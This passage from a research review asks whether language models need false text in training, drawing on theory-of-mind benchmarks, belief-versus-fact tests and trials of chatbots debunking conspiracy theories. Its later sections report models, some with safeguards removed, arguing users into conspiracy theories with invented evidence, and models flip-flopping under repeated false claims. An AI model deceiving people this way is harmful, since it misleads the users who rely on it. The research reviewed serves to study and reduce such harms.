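Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has proposed a more thorough change in a design called Scientist AI. The system would treat what people write as evidence to explain instead of text to imitate. For example, it would represent "vaccines contain tracking chips" as a claim that a particular person made in a particular place. It would separately estimate the probability that the claim is true, based on which account of the world best explains why people say what they do. Distrust and a popular rumour are enough to explain the posts about chips, even if the claim is false.

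Labelling every page of training data with who said it turns each asserted falsehood into a reported one. It also removes the hardest part of labelling, because developers would not have to find the misinformation first or decide what is true.

Bengio's proposal is still mainly a design, and it most needs a test of whether a network can learn from attributed claims without absorbing them. Slocum and colleagues' documents carried warnings stronger than "someone said this", and models trained on them still absorbed plausible falsehoods. The proposal may do better because it attributes true and false claims alike, so the model would constantly see people contradict one another and would need the attributions to predict who says what. But the model would also need some statements whose truth doesn't depend on anyone's word, such as proofs and measurements. Otherwise it could become very good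 at predicting what people claim without learning who is right.

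## Tests of whether models track what other people believe

To help a misinformed person, a model must distinguish the truth from what that person believes. One argument for leaving falsehoods in the training data is that a model needs them to learn how mistaken people think. The closest evidence comes from false-belief tasks, which psychologists devised for children and researchers now give to language models, and from tests of whether a model can acknowledge that a user holds a false belief.

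### The false-belief task and its control

In the original task, from 1983, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is out playing, his mother moves it to a green one. The child being tested has to say where Maxi will look for it when he returns. As Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn recount in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), none of the 3- and 4-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, but 57 percent of those aged 4 to 6 and 86 percent of those aged 6 to 9 did.

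Sean Trott and colleagues wrote 192 such passages for a 2023 study, and several later studies have used them. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) includes one about David and Marta, who have bought wine for a party. David puts the wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta decides it should be cold and moves it to the fridge. David comes back and wants to serve the wine. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model has to supply the next word. The right answer is "garage", although the wine is in the fridge.

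In the true-belief control, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out, so the right answer is "fridge". The control matters because a model could learn that characters in these stories always look where the object was originally. Such a model would get every false-belief passage right without tracking what David saw, but it would get every control wrong.

The passages come from 12 stories, each in 16 versions. The researchers varied what the character saw. They also varied the order in which the passage mentions the two places, so that a model can't succeed by favouring the place mentioned first or last. The final sentence begins "David thinks the wine is in the" in half the passages and "David goes to get the wine from the" in the other half.

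To score a passage, researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two places:

log-odds = log₂(P(garage) / P(fridge)).

A positive value means the model favours the garage, which is the correct answer in the false-belief version and the wrong one in the control. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

### GPT-4 and the transparent bag

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski drew wide attention to these tasks by suggesting that language models might have developed theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, want and feel, without being trained for it. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 did best of the 11 models Kosinski tested, solving 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as a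 six-year-old child.

Tomer Ullman replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of Kosinski's tasks, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. Ullman made the bag transparent so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label had misled her. It failed many such altered versions of tasks it had passed in their standard form.

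Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed Ullman's stories a little at a time to find where the models went wrong. They concluded that the models often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what it holds. When the researchers stated this in the story, many of the errors disappeared. Those errors came from a gap in the models' knowledge of transparent containers, so they are poor evidence about the models' grasp of belief.

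A model's success on these tests can also be misleading. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) compares the task to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead shows that it recognises its reflection by touching the dot. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detected red would pass without recognising anything. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them in the same way. They add that developers may keep training closed models on published test items, which raises scores without changing how the models work. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) accepts that Kosinski included some controls but asks for more, like those researchers use with animals to rule out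 simple learned associations.

An assistant would only need to match people's answers, as long as it did so reliably, including in situations unlike any published test. The altered stories help test that reliability, so they matter even to someone who doesn't care how a model reaches its answers.

### Current frontier models

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on standard tasks. GPT-4 performed at or above human level on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but not on recognising a social blunder. Keller and Eisenmann note that critics thought the result too favourable, because many of the test items were probably in GPT-4's training data.

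More recent models are also less likely to fail when a test is changed slightly. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds a large improvement since 2023. It attributes most of this to models becoming more capable in general, and some to training that teaches them to reason at length before they answer.

Models still score below people on harder tests. FANToM, a benchmark from late 2023, consists of small talk between several people, some of whom miss part of the conversation because they leave or join late. The model has to identify what each person believes, who could answer a given question and who has access to a given fact. On the strictest measure, it gets credit only if it answers every question about the same piece of information correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 percent on this measure in 2023. A post on the forum LessWrong, *frontier models still lag behind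 humans at robust belief*, describes a repeat in 2026 with newer models. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60 percent. People scored 87.5 percent in the original test.

Some of the mistakes would matter in a conversation with a misinformed person. In one case, Josue talks about volunteering in Ecuador before Nathaniel joins the group, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story. GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite mistake and left out people who had been present but had said nothing to confirm that they understood.

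The comparison with 2023 is approximate, because the repeat used a fifth of the conversations and a language model to grade the answers. The benchmark also has faults. For example, in one conversation, a man greets a newcomer by the name of a woman who left earlier. A model answered that he probably mistook her for that woman and would expect her to remember what he had said. The benchmark counts this answer as wrong, but it is a reasonable reading. The post has no scores for the stronger models that the leading developers have since released.

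Another 2026 study, *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models plan and act either to make something true about the world or to make someone hold a particular belief. Every model did better when the goal was a fact about the world. Older models did especially poorly at influencing what one person believed about another person's beliefs, while newer ones did at least as well at this as at influencing a simple belief.

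None of this links the ability to training data, because the developers of these models do not publish their training text. To study that link, researchers have used smaller models with open weights and, in a few cases, open training data.

### What 41 open models learned from text

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the 192 passages to 41 open models from five families. They called a model sensitive to what a character knows if its log-odds were reliably higher when the character had missed the move. This is a weaker requirement than answering correctly, because a model could be sensitive and still score only 50 percent if David's absence raised the odds of "garage" but never enough to make it the more likely word.

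Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. The models averaged 56.4 percent accuracy, and the best, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5 percent. In the 2023 study, 613 people each completed one passage, and 82.7 percent were right. Trott and colleagues also checked whether the models' log-odds could account for the human answers. Some models' log-odds partly predicted which passages people would find hard, but for every model, whether the character had seen the move helped predict people's answers beyond what the log-odds predicted.

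Scores rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But the models in the main sample had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Seven bigger models, with up to 72 billion, were all sensitive but scored between 57.8 and 73.4 percent, no better than the best of the smaller ones. The test also takes the model's next word immediately, so the model has no chance to reason first. The gap between 74.5 and 82.7 percent is therefore weak evidence about frontier models. The more useful finding is that training on text alone can produce some sensitivity to what people know.

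Rivière and colleagues used saved checkpoints from two families of open models to study when this ability appears during training. OLMo 2 models had trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens by the end of the main stage of pretraining, while Pythia models had trained on about 300 billion. Pythia models of every size, up to 12 billion parameters, stayed at chance. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion parameters, despite training on far more text. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, towards the end of pretraining. The ability apparently needs both a large enough model and a great deal of text. The two families also trained on different kinds of text, which could explain part of the contrast between them, but not the late improvement within OLMo 2.

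Kouwenhoven and colleagues, working at the same time, found a similar delay. OLMo 2 passed a grammar test after training on only 0.05 percent of its text. It did better than chance on false-belief tests only after 12.5 percent, 250 times as much, and its scores continued to fluctuate. They searched the training data and found none of the test stories, so the models had not memorised the answers. The models could still have learned the pattern from the many published stories of the same type.

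### What the word "thinks" does

Both studies of OLMo 2 found that the ending of the passage strongly affected the answer. The table gives Kouwenhoven and colleagues' results at the end of pretraining.

| OLMo 2 model | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0% | 29.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| 7 billion | 4.2% | 56.2% | 100% | 68.8% |
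| 13 billion | 54.2% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 18.8% |
| 32 billion | 83.3% | 97.9% | 75.0% | 35.4% |

When the sentence began "David thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model usually chose the garage whether or not David had seen Marta move the wine, so its high score in the second column of results is not good evidence that it recognised false beliefs. With "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model nearly always gave the wine's real location. Only the largest model did well with the same wording both when David had seen the move and when he hadn't, and only with "goes to get". This result is the best evidence in the table that a model was following what David saw.

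Kouwenhoven and colleagues offer a linguistic explanation. Someone who says "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" usually doesn't know whether Bo went, or knows that Bo didn't. A speaker who knew that Bo had gone would normally say "knows". So "thinks" often appears in text where the belief is doubtful or wrong, and a model can learn to expect a mistaken belief whenever it reads the word. Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" also made people more likely to choose the first location, by an amount in the middle of the range for the models.

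To test whether the word itself was responsible, Kouwenhoven and colleagues computed the average difference between the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant's activations on the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of other stories. Adding this difference to the model's activations on "goes to get" passages raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model therefore has an internal signal that someone is thinking something, which pushes it towards attributing a false belief to that person.

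Rivière and colleagues found a more serious confusion when they asked about Marta. She moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the 13-billion-parameter model favoured the garage. It favoured the garage more strongly when David had been away, although his absence doesn't affect what Marta knows. The model could usually say where the wine was at the start and end of the story, and it learned to do this before it improved on false beliefs. But when asked who had first put the wine in the garage, it favoured Marta. So it could predict where David would look without correctly tracking what he had done.

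Post-training only partly changes these habits. Across 17 open models, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions reduced the effect of wording, while training it to reason increased the effect. The second result seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning makes frontier models more robust. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, like Trott and colleagues, scored the next word directly, which probably explains the difference because the reasoning models had no chance to reason before answering.

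An assistant with this bias would treat some correct beliefs as mistakes. If a user writes "my sister thinks the clinic moved her appointment", the sister may have read the clinic's message correctly. A model that took "thinks" as a sign of error would try to explain a mistake that nobody had made.

### When the user is the one who is wrong

In a false-belief story, the model reads about someone else's false belief, but an assistant more often deals with a user who states one directly. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this second case, KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation), which has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Its main method is to use the same statement in questions about the world and in questions about a person. One of its false statements is that the First Crusade set out to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule.

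| The model reads | The question | Right answer when *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Is it true that *p*? | No |
| I believe that *p* | Is it true that *p*? | No |
| I believe that *p* | Do I believe that *p*? | Yes |
| Mary believes that *p* | Does Mary believe that *p*? | Yes |

The user has just given the answer to the third question, but models still answered it correctly only 54.4 percent of the time on average when *p* was false, compared with 92.1 percent when *p* was true.

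The later journal version covered 24 models. The publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. This was only slightly better than the 38.6 percent for older models. The newer models were over 91 percent accurate at judging whether the statements were true. When the belief was Mary's instead of the user's, they were only 1.6 percent less accurate for false beliefs than for true ones, compared with 15.5 percent for older models.

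The newer models could therefore tell that a statement was false and that someone else believed it, but they had difficulty when the user believed it. James Zou, who led the study, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what fraction the user believes is in use. ChatGPT explains that the 10 percent figure is a myth and doesn't answer the question.

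Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten newer or similar open models and found that this effect depends on the wording of the question. They repeated the "Do I believe" question with 18 expressions in place of "believe". The models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false statements than on true ones with "believe", and 50 points less accurate with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false statements.

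This reversal is consistent with models checking whether the claim is true and ignoring the question of whether the user doubts it. If the user doubts a false claim, such a model agrees with the doubt and answers "yes", which happens to be right. If the user doubts a true claim, the model answers "no", which is wrong because the user does doubt it.

The models' written reasoning supports this. When the claim about the Crusade was introduced with "I suppose that", one model noted that the Holy Land was under Muslim rule and that the pope's name was wrong too, then answered "no". The models correctly identified users' false beliefs 25.1 percent of the time when their reasoning was mainly fact-checking, and 75.8 percent of the time otherwise. Nguyen and Salim then added a sentence to the prompt telling the model that its job was to answer the question about the user's belief, not to check facts.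 The table shows some of the results for "believe".

| Model | True beliefs acknowledged | False beliefs acknowledged | False beliefs, told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 99% | 85% | 100% |
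| Qwen 3.5, 35 billion (3 billion active) | 94% | 33% | 96% |

Newer models did not always score better. Two of the three Qwen 3.5 models in the table, which date from 2026, did much worse than a Llama model from 2024. Larger models scored better within most families, but the largest Qwen model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each word, did about as badly as the 9-billion-parameter one. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models.

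Adding a single sentence fixed most of the problem, so the models already had the ability but misread the question. Training them on more false text would be an odd remedy for this. Developers have taught assistants to correct falsehoods, and they do so even when the user has asked about something else. Changing post-training or the standing instructions looks more promising, but Nguyen and Salim point out that an instruction not to check facts could also stop a model from correcting a user who needs it. In real conversations an assistant can acknowledge the belief and correct it by saying, "You told me you believe that, but it's a myth." KaBLE's multiple-choice format gives no credit for the correction.

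### Tracking a belief and knowing its content

False-belief tasks and KaBLE can show only a limited amount about training on falsehoods, because the prompt contains all the facts the model needs. The passage states where David left the wine and that he was out when Marta moved it, and the user in KaBLE states the false belief outright. The model has to apply a general rule, roughly that people go on believing what they last saw or heard until something changes their minds.

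To learn that rule from text, a model presumably needs accounts of people who were mistaken, but those accounts can be accurate. A court report may describe someone who drove off in a stranger's car, thinking it was their own. A history may explain that a general planned a retreat over a bridge, not knowing it had fallen the night before. An accident investigation may set out what the crew wrongly believed about their altitude and why. These are all reported falsehoods, so curated-only training would keep them. A developer who also removed novels would lose a large supply of mistaken characters but would still have these factual accounts.

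To predict what a believer in a particular conspiracy theory will say next, a model needs text about that theory, not just the general rule. If a user says the moon landings were staged because the flag appears to wave, the model can use the rule to infer that the user thinks the flag waved in a breeze, but not what else the user has probably heard.

Even so, that text does not have to assert the theory, since accurate reports can list most of its claims. Text that asserts falsehoods is clearly better only for showing how believers themselves reason, which the false-belief task does not measure.

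A model can be good at tracking what people believe without knowing a particular theory, or know the theory and still track beliefs badly. If it tracks beliefs well but was not trained on the theory, it can ask the user to explain it and follow the explanation, much as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use a passage on a subject missing from their training. A model that knows the theory but tracks beliefs badly might assume that a user who has heard a single rumour about vaccines believes everything that committed opponents of vaccination believe. Zou raises a related worry in the interview with Stanford, that a model may fall back on stereotypes when it forms a picture of its user. Training on more text by conspiracy theorists would help a model understand them, but would also give it more material for a stereotype.

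### Whether false text teaches the ability

None of these studies removed reports of belief or false claims from a model's training text to see whether its performance changed. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say that finding out how much models rely on a learned pattern would require pretraining them on text without the standard false-belief stories. That experiment would be valuable, but it would remove stories about misplaced objects and leave in false claims such as conspiracy theories. The idea that a model needs false text to track what people believe is therefore a conjecture.

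This view has some support. To predict the next sentence written by someone who thinks the moon landings were staged, a model has to work out what the writer assumes, with no narrator to point out the mistake. That is closer to a conversation with a misinformed user than the story about the wine is. Joshi and colleagues' small network learned something similar about its invented agents, since it predicted false answers from those that had been wrong so far.

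The errors models make give the conjecture little support, though. In KaBLE, the models fail because they check facts when the user has asked about something else. In the stories, the larger OLMo 2 models are too likely to treat a belief as mistaken when it is introduced with "thinks". If they learned this from text in which beliefs are usually wrong, more such text could make the problem worse. Accurate accounts of people whose beliefs were correct might help more.

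Research on children offers an analogy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite studies that link children's success on false-belief tasks to their command of negation, verbs such as "think", and sentences with one clause inside another, such as "she thinks that it's in the box". Trott and colleagues cite other studies, including training studies, to support the view that exposure to language improves reasoning about minds, but caution that not all of this evidence is causal.

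The analogy has limits. Children also watch people search in the wrong place, and some psychologists argue, though others disagree, that infants under two can pass a version of the task that doesn't depend on complex language. Children also need far less language. The first OLMo 2 models to beat chance had been trained on orders of magnitude more words than a person encounters in a lifetime. The relevant talk is also specifically about what people think, such as a parent explaining that Grandpa thought it was Tuesday. So far as the analogy holds, it supports keeping accurate reports of mistaken beliefs in training data, but not adding propaganda.

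An ablation could test the conjecture directly by removing asserted and reported falsehoods separately, then testing the models on false-belief stories, their true-belief controls and KaBLE. It would also need separately scored questions about the content of particular theories, so that a gain in knowledge was not mistaken for a gain in tracking what other people believe.

This would cost much more than the filtering experiments so far. Li and colleagues' models were the same size as the OLMo 2 model that was still failing after 4 trillion tokens, and were trained on far less text. O'Brien and colleagues' larger models would be close to the point where OLMo 2 first beat chance. Below that point, every version of the corpus would probably produce a model that scores at chance, and the experimenters could mistake this for evidence that the false text made no difference. They would need models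 of at least 7 billion parameters and probably several trillion tokens for each version. A cheaper alternative would be to start from a partly trained model, just before the ability appears, and vary only its remaining training text.

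## Answering misinformed people, detecting deception and explaining errors

A model that knows what people wrongly believe should be better at talking with them, noticing when someone is trying to deceive them, and explaining their mistakes. The most direct evidence is about talking with them, and it comes from trials in which people who believe a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

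*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known trial. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked with it about something unrelated. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. Discussing the theory lowered belief in it by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted at least two months. It appeared across many theories and among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Participants' belief in conspiracy theories they had not discussed fell too. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker evaluated claims the model had made and rated 99.2 percent of them true, 0.8 percent misleading and none false.

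In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the trial. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan writes that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still show belief falling by about 20 percent. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments.

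Training data drawn from much of the web will include a great deal about popular conspiracy theories, from both believers and debunkers. The trial shows that a model trained on such data can change minds. But neither it nor the trials that followed included a comparison model trained without this material, so they don't show that the material helped.

### What makes the conversations work

Believers might have responded to the facts, to the apparent neutrality of a machine, or to having someone listen patiently. To find out, Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated the conversations with 1,290 Americans, changing one feature at a time (*Just the Facts*, 2026). The table shows the main versions.

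| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| The model informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| The model's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| People know beforehand that it will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| People think of the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The model may not use evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

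Only the ban on evidence clearly weakened the effect. Under the ban, the model still said that the theory was false, but it relied on analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of 11 September 2001. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Tone and length may still matter somewhat, because each altered version had about 130 participants, too few to detect differences smaller than six or seven points. Because the ban removed facts, sources and reasoning together, it is unclear how much each contributes.

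A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. The full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points. A single message written in reply to the person's stated reasons lowered it by 11.8 points, and a conversation about an unrelated subject lowered it by 1.4 points.

The content of a dialogue seems to matter more than who people think they are talking to. In an experiment with 955 people, reported in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that belief fell by a comparable amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that short dialogues with a large language model also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories.

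The benefit may not extend to false claims people meet later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations did not give people a lasting ability to tell true claims from false ones. All these participants had also agreed to take part in an online study, and getting a committed believer to talk to a debunking chatbot is much harder.

Because accurate evidence produced the effect in these trials, they support training on falsehoods less than they seem to. A model trained only on curated text would have plenty of accurate evidence, though it might not know which piece a particular believer needed.

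### Why a rebuttal has to fit the believer's version

One claim the models made in *Just the Facts* was that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge. That fact helps answer someone who thinks the moon landings were staged because the flag seems to wave, but not someone puzzled by the lack of stars in the photographs. The second person needs to hear that a camera set for bright sunlit ground can't pick up faint stars.

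Addressing the believer's actual argument matters most when it starts from something true. A popular argument about 11 September starts from the correct claim that burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. A model that knew only the official account might insist that the fires were extremely hot, which the believer would hear as an evasion. It would be better to agree with the claim, then explain that steel loses about half its strength at roughly 600°C, so a loaded beam can fail long before it melts.

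An engineering textbook covers how heat weakens steel, but it has no reason to mention that this fact rebuts a conspiracy theory. That connection appears mainly in writing about the theory, including accurate debunkings. A curated corpus would therefore contain it if the filter kept text that reports falsehoods. A capable model might also make the connection unaided once a user had stated the argument.

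It is uncertain how much fitting the messages to a person's reasons contributes to the results, because *Just the Facts* didn't test equally factual messages that ignored those reasons. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Conversations about each person's own claim lowered confidence in it more than simply stating that it was incorrect. But the simple statement neither gave evidence nor addressed the person's reasons, so the comparison can't separate the effect of evidence from the effect of fit.

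### Theories newer than the model

Conspiracy theories that are only days old can be used to test whether a model needs to have trained on a theory to rebut it. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and a second 6 to 8 days after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They used Gemini models that Google had released before the shootings, so the models could not have learned about either event in training.

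The main analyses covered 472 people in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second, all with conspiratorial views of the shooting. Some discussed their theory with Gemini, some debated with it whether cats or dogs make better companions, and some read a list of 15 checked facts about the shooting. Discussing the theory lowered belief by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second compared with the pet debate. Compared with reading the list, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list alone lowered belief by little more than a point.

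This indirectly supports fitting the answer to the person. The conversations differed from the list in several ways, but *Just the Facts* suggests that neither the back-and-forth nor the intention to persuade adds very much. The main remaining difference is that the conversations addressed what each person had said. However, this comparison is between separate studies, and few facts were available so soon after the shootings.

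Gemini's methods depended on how much was known. Almost nothing had come out about the man who shot at Trump, so the model used less evidence than models did against older theories. It put more emphasis on how little was known yet, on reliable sources, and on open questions that invited people to reflect. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in that case the model's arguments were much like those models use against older theories.

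The model also wrongly told people in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered. A model that has never heard of an event can mistake a true report for a false one, and confidently denying a well-publicised murder is unlikely to make anyone less suspicious.

So a model can have some success rebutting a theory it never trained on. Belief fell less than it did for older theories, although the studies used different models and different rules for who counted as a believer. Gemini had also presumably trained on decades of older theories about staged attacks and cover-ups, and new theories borrow heavily from those. The experiments therefore suggest that a model doesn't need text about each particular theory, but they don't show how it would do if it had never read about any.

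### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

Models can use the same skills to mislead. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told a model to argue for or against it. In three experiments they allowed the model to lie, and in the other they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

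| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o as OpenAI released it | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

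When models could lie, truth had no consistent advantage. One participant's rating of the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 out of 100 after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. People also rated GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than its arguments against them, and thought the two sides were about equally unbiased. A friendly manner may make this worse. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it gave them misinformation.

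The instruction to stay accurate cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and barely affected debunking. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory. Often it began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even without the accuracy instruction, GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the order to promote the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

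Corrections worked too. People in the first experiment had a second conversation, which revealed that the model had misled them and rebutted its false claims. Their belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. The participant who had reached 99 on the aircraft ended at 10. Outside an experiment, however, people misled by a chatbot don't routinely get a correction.

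People were also more careful about what they would share. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after talking to one of four newer models. The share of people who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after conversations against it, and rose by at most 8.8 points with any model after conversations in favour.

These results would be an argument for curated training if a model that had never read about a conspiracy theory were worse at promoting it. The experiments didn't test that, and two details make it doubtful. First, most of what GPT-4o said in favour of the theories was accurate. It misled people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, and a curated corpus would still contain those facts. Second, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly invented their evidence, which takes little knowledge of what real believers say.

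GPT-5.2 shows that a model can know these theories well enough to argue against them and still decline to promote them. It differs from the other models in how readily it follows an order to mislead, which is a tendency rather than knowledge. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies, post-training is a more promising way to address this tendency than filtering.

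There is still a case for filtering misinformation out of the training data of models whose weights anyone can download. A malicious user can remove safeguards that developers added in post-training, as the researchers did with GPT-4o, but teaching a model knowledge it never acquired is harder. However, filtering would protect less against misinformation than against hazardous biology, because a user can paste a conspiracy theory into the prompt far more easily than a body of biological knowledge.

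People who believe a falsehood may also get a model to accept it just by repeating it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users kept repeating a false statement to seven models. Depending on the model, between 0.08 and 12.3 percent of responses affirmed the statement, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it. One of the statements was apparently that a square has five sides. No model gets that wrong for lack of knowledge, so the remedy is to train models to hold their position, whatever their training data contained.

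### Detecting misinformation, propaganda and scams

In a conversation about a conspiracy theory, the user states the claim, whereas a detector has to find false or deceptive text in a stream that is mostly honest. Exposure to examples should help, but testing a detector on false and true texts can easily make it look better than it is, because the two sets differ in more than their truth.

Suppose a developer trains a detector on news agency reports, labelled true, and chain emails, labelled false. These texts fill only two cells of this table.

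| | Sober style | Sensational style |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | A news agency reports a vaccine recall | A tabloid shouts that washing your hands could save your life |
| **False** | A forged agency report announces a recall that never happened | A chain email says that vaccines contain tracking chips |

The detector could score perfectly by classifying texts on tone alone. It would pass the forgery and flag the tabloid's sound advice. Testing it on new chain emails wouldn't reveal the problem, because tone gives the right answer there too. A developer has to add examples to the other two cells, ideally by pairing each false text with a true one in the same style, as Tian and Rizoiu did with their statements about capital cities.

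The immunization experiments of Raza and colleagues come closest to comparing familiar and new falsehoods. The model they trained on corrected health misinformation rejected new false claims about health more often than new false claims about politics. But the test contained no true claims, so its results fill only the bottom row of the table and can't rule out that the model had learned to recognize a style.

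Experiments on toxic text give conflicting evidence on whether a model needs bad examples in pretraining. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text made their models worse at recognising toxicity. When Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced toxic passages with harmless ones, their models became slightly better at recognising it. If the second result also held for falsehoods, a model trained on enough accurate text, with the falsehoods filtered out, could detect them adequately.

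Models do well on falsehoods that the user names. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, the company behind the 2025 Pravda test. They built queries from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and were less likely than search engines to pass on falsehoods uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse. The test shows that current products can handle known propaganda, but it doesn't show whether their training or their search tools were responsible.

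Propaganda made of true statements is much harder to catch. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments. About 94 percent of its claims were not rated false, yet people's belief in the theories still rose. A detector that checked each sentence against a database would pass nearly all of that text. Catching it would require identifying what the text left out, and knowledge of how propagandists usually build a case helps with that.

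Scams pose a different problem because the important falsehood is about who is writing and why. A scammer may pose as a tax office, demand payment today in gift cards, and tell the recipient not to inform the bank. An encyclopedia can't disprove the claim that this person owes tax, but the message is recognizable as a scam because it follows a script of urgency, secrecy and irreversible payment.

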